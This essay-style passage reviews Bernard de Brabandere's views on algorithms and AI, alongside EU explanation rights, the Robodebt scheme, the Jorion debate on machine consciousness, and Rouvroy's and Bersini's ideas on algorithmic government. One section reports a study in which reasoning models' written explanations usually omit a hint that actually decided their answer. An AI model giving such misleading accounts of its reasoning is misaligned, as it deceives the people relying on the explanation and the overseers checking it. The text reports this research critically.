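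The largest models are too complex for even their developers to understand, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for a particular result. The bank can blame the developer, and the developer can blame the data. The officials behind Robodebt could not blame complexity, because their rule was a simple division. Secrecy, technical difficulty and complexity overlap in practice, but their remedies differ. Disclosure addresses secrecy, a plain-language account addresses technical difficulty, and complexity may call for a simpler model.

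### The right to an explanation in Europe

European law gives people some protection against each kind of opacity. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives them the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

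The word "solely" left a gap, because a credit agency could argue that it only calculated a score, and a bank could argue that an employee had made the decision. The EU Court of Justice closed much of this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA. It ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the Court settled what such an agency must explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated check found the customer not creditworthy enough. The Court held that such customers can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, but it may be enough to tell the customer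 how far different personal data would have changed the result. An agency that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

The ruling does much to overcome secrecy and technical difficulty, but less to overcome complexity, because a court that orders an explanation still cannot make an unreadable model readable. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that companies could more easily rely on the contract exception.

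Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, covers decisions made using high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring, credit, public benefits and emergency triage. A person significantly harmed by such a decision has the right to ask the organisation that made it for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even when a human made the final decision with the system's help.

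Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026, but people may be unable to rely on it before the end of 2027. It depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which appears to be among the provisions that an amendment postponed. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that the amendment delayed the duties for high-risk systems, including record-keeping and human oversight, to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

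### Explanations that models write

A company with a duty to explain its decisions might have a language model write the explanations, since such models readily produce fluent reasons for their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether those reasons are the real ones. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint.

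The explanations mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1. Those that left it out were longer on average, so a detailed explanation was not a sign of an honest one. Both models date from early 2025, and the percentages may not hold for later ones. But a customer who received such an explanation would have had no way to tell that it omitted the factor that decided the case.

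The Court suggested changing a person's data and comparing the results, a method that does not depend on what a model writes about itself. A doctor could have tried this on the pneumonia model by changing "asthma" to "no asthma". With the invented numbers, the predicted risk would have risen from 5 to 10 per cent, and the doctor would have known that something was wrong. The method would help the pasta buyer less, because she would learn that different groceries would have lowered her premium, but not whether the insurer had any reason to think her a bad driver.

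## Reviews, interviews and later debate

### The missing reviews

Searches for *Petite philosophie des algorithmes sournois* found no review, interview or broadcast about it. Some searches included the names of the Belgian publications L'Écho, Le Soir, La Libre or Trends-Tendances, but none included the broadcaster RTBF, the weekly Le Vif, or the French publications Les Echos, Le Monde and Philosophie Magazine. Search engines also miss many paywalled articles, so reviews may well exist.

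If the reported year is wrong, any reviews or interviews may date from another year. The author's note on de Brabandere for the e-book *Platon vs Aristote* names a different Eyrolles title, *Petite philosophie des arguments fallacieux* ("A little philosophy of fallacious arguments"), from 2021. The two titles follow the same pattern, so the books could be companions. Counts of de Brabandere's books suggest that the algorithms book appeared before October 2019. Debongnie counted the digital-transformation book as his nineteenth that month, and Peter Lang, on its publicity page, counts a book from November 2024 as his twenty-second. The fallacies book and *Be Logical, Be Creative, Be Critical* would fill the two places in between. But publishers differ over whether a reworked edition is a new book, and a single miscount would invalidate this inference.

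Debongnie's notice is about the other book, but it gives one reader's description of de Brabandere's method. Debongnie found the book easy to read and very instructive, and thought de Brabandere both a scientist and a humanist. To observe a change, de Brabandere first looks for a fixed point, here the pairing of matter and information. He then observes that people thought matter was unlimited and information limited, when the reverse is true, and that information has replaced matter as the economy's centre of gravity. This is a bold simplification, since computers need electricity, metals and water, but it makes a large subject easy to discuss. Debongnie raises no objections to it.

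Most of the other material comes from people with ties to de Brabandere. Martin Reeves interviewed him for a podcast of the BCG Henderson Institute, where de Brabandere is an alumni fellow, and Haanaes is his friend and former BCG colleague. Peter Lang uses its page for publicity, inviting readers to post reviews on Amazon and offering a video call with the author as a competition prize. These sources are good evidence of his views, but nobody in them challenges him.

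### Two English books

De Brabandere's English-language book exists in two versions with nearly the same title. *Be Logical, Be Creative, Be Critical: The Art of Thinking in a Digital World*, written with Lina Benmehrez, came out on 3 December 2021 and has 120 pages, according to SIDE. Peter Lang published *The Art of Thinking in a Digital World* in November 2024, with the old title as its subtitle and a 2025 copyright date. It has 200 pages, and Peter Lang's catalogue lists de Brabandere as the only author. But IMD introduced *Eureka! The art of creative thinking in a digital world* (de Brabandere, Benmehrez and Leyder, 2024), an extract from the forthcoming book, as the work of three co-authors. The third, Jonas Leyder, is a sociology graduate with an interest in digital cultures.

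OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two versions, and Peter Lang's summary lists it among the technologies that influence how people think. The general position had changed little. Decitre reports that in 2021 de Brabandere and Benmehrez wanted readers to learn to use the internet rather than be used by it, and to understand AI's limits so they could benefit from it. According to the 2024 summary, a machine can be neither creative nor responsible, so people will have to think more as the number of machines grows.

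According to the BCG Henderson Institute, de Brabandere suggests that companies use new tools to reinvent themselves creatively instead of using current ones to optimise what they already do. An optimising program works towards whatever goal its users set. To take an example that is not his, a video-rental chain could have used software to stock exactly the right number of copies of every film, and streaming would still have ruined it.

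This advice is useful to people who buy algorithms, but much less useful to people assessed using them, such as the Australians who received Robodebt letters. They had usually done the necessary thinking already and knew the debt was wrong.

De Brabandere rejects the common fear that AI will make its users think less. He told Haanaes that AI is "a reason to think more, and definitely not to think less". This is advice, however, and doesn't show how people will behave. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied AI's effect on learning in a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils. Pupils who practised mathematics with a plain version of GPT-4 solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17 per cent lower in the subsequent exam, which everyone sat unaided. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm.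 The fear is therefore justified for some uses of AI, and the design of the tool may matter as much as the user's resolve to keep thinking.

### A title for a novel

Paul Jorion, a Belgian anthropologist and economist, openly disagreed with de Brabandere's view of AI in a March 2024 interview with L'Écho, *With AI, we have created something that is more intelligent* (2024). De Brabandere did not take part. Jorion had written a book about the singularity, the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence and goes on to improve itself. He dated the singularity to 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The copy of the interview on Jorion's blog names Marc Lambrechts as the interviewer.

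Lambrechts asked about Jorion's claim that machines are conscious and contrasted it with de Brabandere's view. In his summary, a computer can simulate discomfort but cannot feel it. Even as it gets better at imitating emotions, it remains a pile of metal or plastic parts. De Brabandere also thought that a machine would never come up with a good title for a novel.

Jorion replied that all of this had been true until GPT-4. A reader of his blog had shown him a poem by Jacques Prévert and argued that no machine could match it. Jorion explained Prévert's technique to the machine and judged its third attempt better than Prévert's poem. He was convinced that machines were already conscious. He added that, even if consciousness was still months or years away, AI already gave people knowledge that would multiply their ability to think about any problem.

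The poem is evidence about literary skill, and Jorion has a good case on that point. In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery gave non-expert readers poems by ten well-known poets and imitations by a model older than GPT-4. The readers could not reliably tell them apart and rated the imitations higher on most qualities. But a good poem is weak evidence that its author feels anything, and de Brabandere had already accepted that machines would imitate emotions better and better.

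Jorion came closer to the question of feeling in a comment under the interview. One of his readers, following the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, distinguished the primary consciousness that people share with other animals from the higher-order kind that came with language. The reader expected a conscious machine to need the primary kind first. Jorion answered that evolution had taken that route but machines did not have to, and that language models had gone straight to higher-order consciousness. His position is coherent, but he treats fluent language as proof of consciousness, and de Brabandere denies that a good imitation proves this.

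Neither de Brabandere nor Jorion has shown that the other is wrong about whether computers can feel. De Brabandere's argument also has a gap. Describing a computer as a pile of parts cannot settle whether it feels, because a brain is a pile of cells. He would have to say what cells do that chips cannot, and Lambrechts's summary includes no such explanation. Jorion has a commercial interest in the question because he co-founded Pribor, a three-person company developing what it calls Self-Aware Machines.

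On the title, de Brabandere has since given ground. Haanaes and de Brabandere describe a writer who finishes a 300-page novel and asks ChatGPT to suggest a title. It offers some that the writer might never have considered, and the writer chooses. But if the writer takes one of these, the machine has come up with a good title, which is what Lambrechts reported de Brabandere as saying could never happen. (Lambrechts was paraphrasing, and de Brabandere may have put it less absolutely.)

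De Brabandere now says that people contribute the final choice, because nobody can choose a title by reason alone. "The last mile is to give up rationality", he says. This is true of people, but it does not rule out machines, because a language model does not normally reason its way to each word either. It calculates how likely each possible next word is and usually draws one at random, favouring likelier words.

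### Creativity and responsibility

In 2026, de Brabandere argues more broadly that AI has two fundamental limits. He says the first is creativity, because a machine can connect patterns and generate options but cannot escape its programming and abandon its assumptions entirely.

Jorion's interview contains a good counterexample to the creativity limit, from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly from games that people had played. A successor, AlphaGo Zero (which Jorion mistakenly calls AlphaZero), started from the rules alone and beat it 100 games to 0. Go teachers had long discouraged players from invading a corner very early. DeepMind's programs did so often, and professionals adopted the move. So a program did abandon an assumption that experts had long shared. De Brabandere could reply that it never questioned the game itself, but very few human Go players have done that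 either, and people don't usually call them uncreative. The creativity limit therefore looks weak as a prediction about what machines can produce.

The second limit, responsibility, is stronger because it does not depend on what machines can do. De Brabandere says he does not *want* to assign certain responsibilities to a machine. His example is a chief executive who commits to a strategy knowing that it may fail. In his view, the strategy becomes good when a human being decides to take that risk. This goes too far, since deciding to take a risk does not make a bad strategy good. But the decision does give employees and shareholders a person to hold to account.

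Some organisations would prefer that nobody be held accountable. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard the case of a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. De Brabandere's principle leads to the same result and applies equally to a bank that blames its credit model.

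### Government by data

De Brabandere usually writes for a person who has to think something through, often a manager. Antoinette Rouvroy, a philosopher of law at the University of Namur, writes about the same technology as a way of governing people. She calls it *gouvernementalité algorithmique*, algorithmic governmentality. In a 2013 article she and the philosopher Thomas Berns described how it works:

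1. Organisations collect the traces that people leave behind, often for no particular purpose.
2. Programs search these data for correlations, without a hypothesis to test.
3. Organisations use the resulting profiles to anticipate what individuals will do, and act on them or their surroundings first.

The third step explains the title of Hourdeaux's (2015) interview article, *L'algorithme n'est « pas un système de prediction mais d’intervention »* (the algorithm is "not a system of prediction but of intervention"). Acting first can also hide mistakes, as with the bank's rejected loan applicants, who never get the chance to repay.

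De Brabandere's book reportedly treats the confusion of correlation with causation as an error of judgment that better reasoning could correct. On Rouvroy's account, an organisation may understand the difference and still act on the correlation because it works well enough for its purposes. Teaching logic to the Australian insurer's managers would therefore not help the pasta buyers. The buyers would also find it hard to protest together, because they do not know that a program has grouped them by their groceries.

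De Brabandere and Rouvroy are closer in their views on numbers. The March–April 2020 issue of the Belgian magazine Imagine, which published Rouvroy's views, refers to the "aura" of objectivity that surrounds algorithms and big data. Her concern is political, because people see less reason to argue about a decision that seems to come straight from the facts.

Her theory fits targeted advertising and credit scoring better than it fits Robodebt, whose victims could challenge a written rule in tribunals and courts. It may also overstate how much such systems influence behaviour, as eBay's test of its search advertisements suggests.

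### Algorithms by the people

Hugues Bersini, a professor of computer science at the Université libre de Bruxelles, sees much more good in government by algorithm. His slides for the Belgian Senate, *La gouvernance algorithmique* (Bersini, 2018), begin by describing a world that is becoming more complex and slipping out of control, with environmental, economic and social threats and widespread distrust of politicians. He proposes algorithms that restrict some freedoms with people's consent and for everybody's benefit, and calls them a soft, benevolent big brother. His examples include public transport, energy use, access to education and predictive policing.

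Predictive policing is a poor example of something that benefits everybody. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published policing algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. It would have directed the police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. The records showed where the police had looked for drugs before, and the algorithm would have sent them back to the same places.

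Bersini also has doubts. In its description of an earlier book of his, the publisher predicts that what is forbidden will become truly impossible and that deprivation will replace punishment, then asks whether we really want this. A car that cannot exceed the speed limit, for example, would save lives, but its driver could not speed even to reach a hospital. There would also be no fine to contest, and so no hearing at which a judge might find the rule unreasonable. Robodebt's victims, by contrast, had a debt notice they could take to a tribunal. Bersini (2023) returned to the issue in *Algocratie*, whose subtitle asks whether we are going to give power to algorithms.

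Bersini's answer to the problem of control is the subtitle of the Senate slides, "for the people, by the people". De Brabandere's related remark about women or Ethiopians programming the world's algorithms concerned whose views get into the code, whereas Bersini wants to change who has the authority to write it. Such a change could have helped in Australia, where a panel that included a few casual workers would probably have spotted Robodebt's flaw within minutes. The panel would also have needed the power to stop the scheme.
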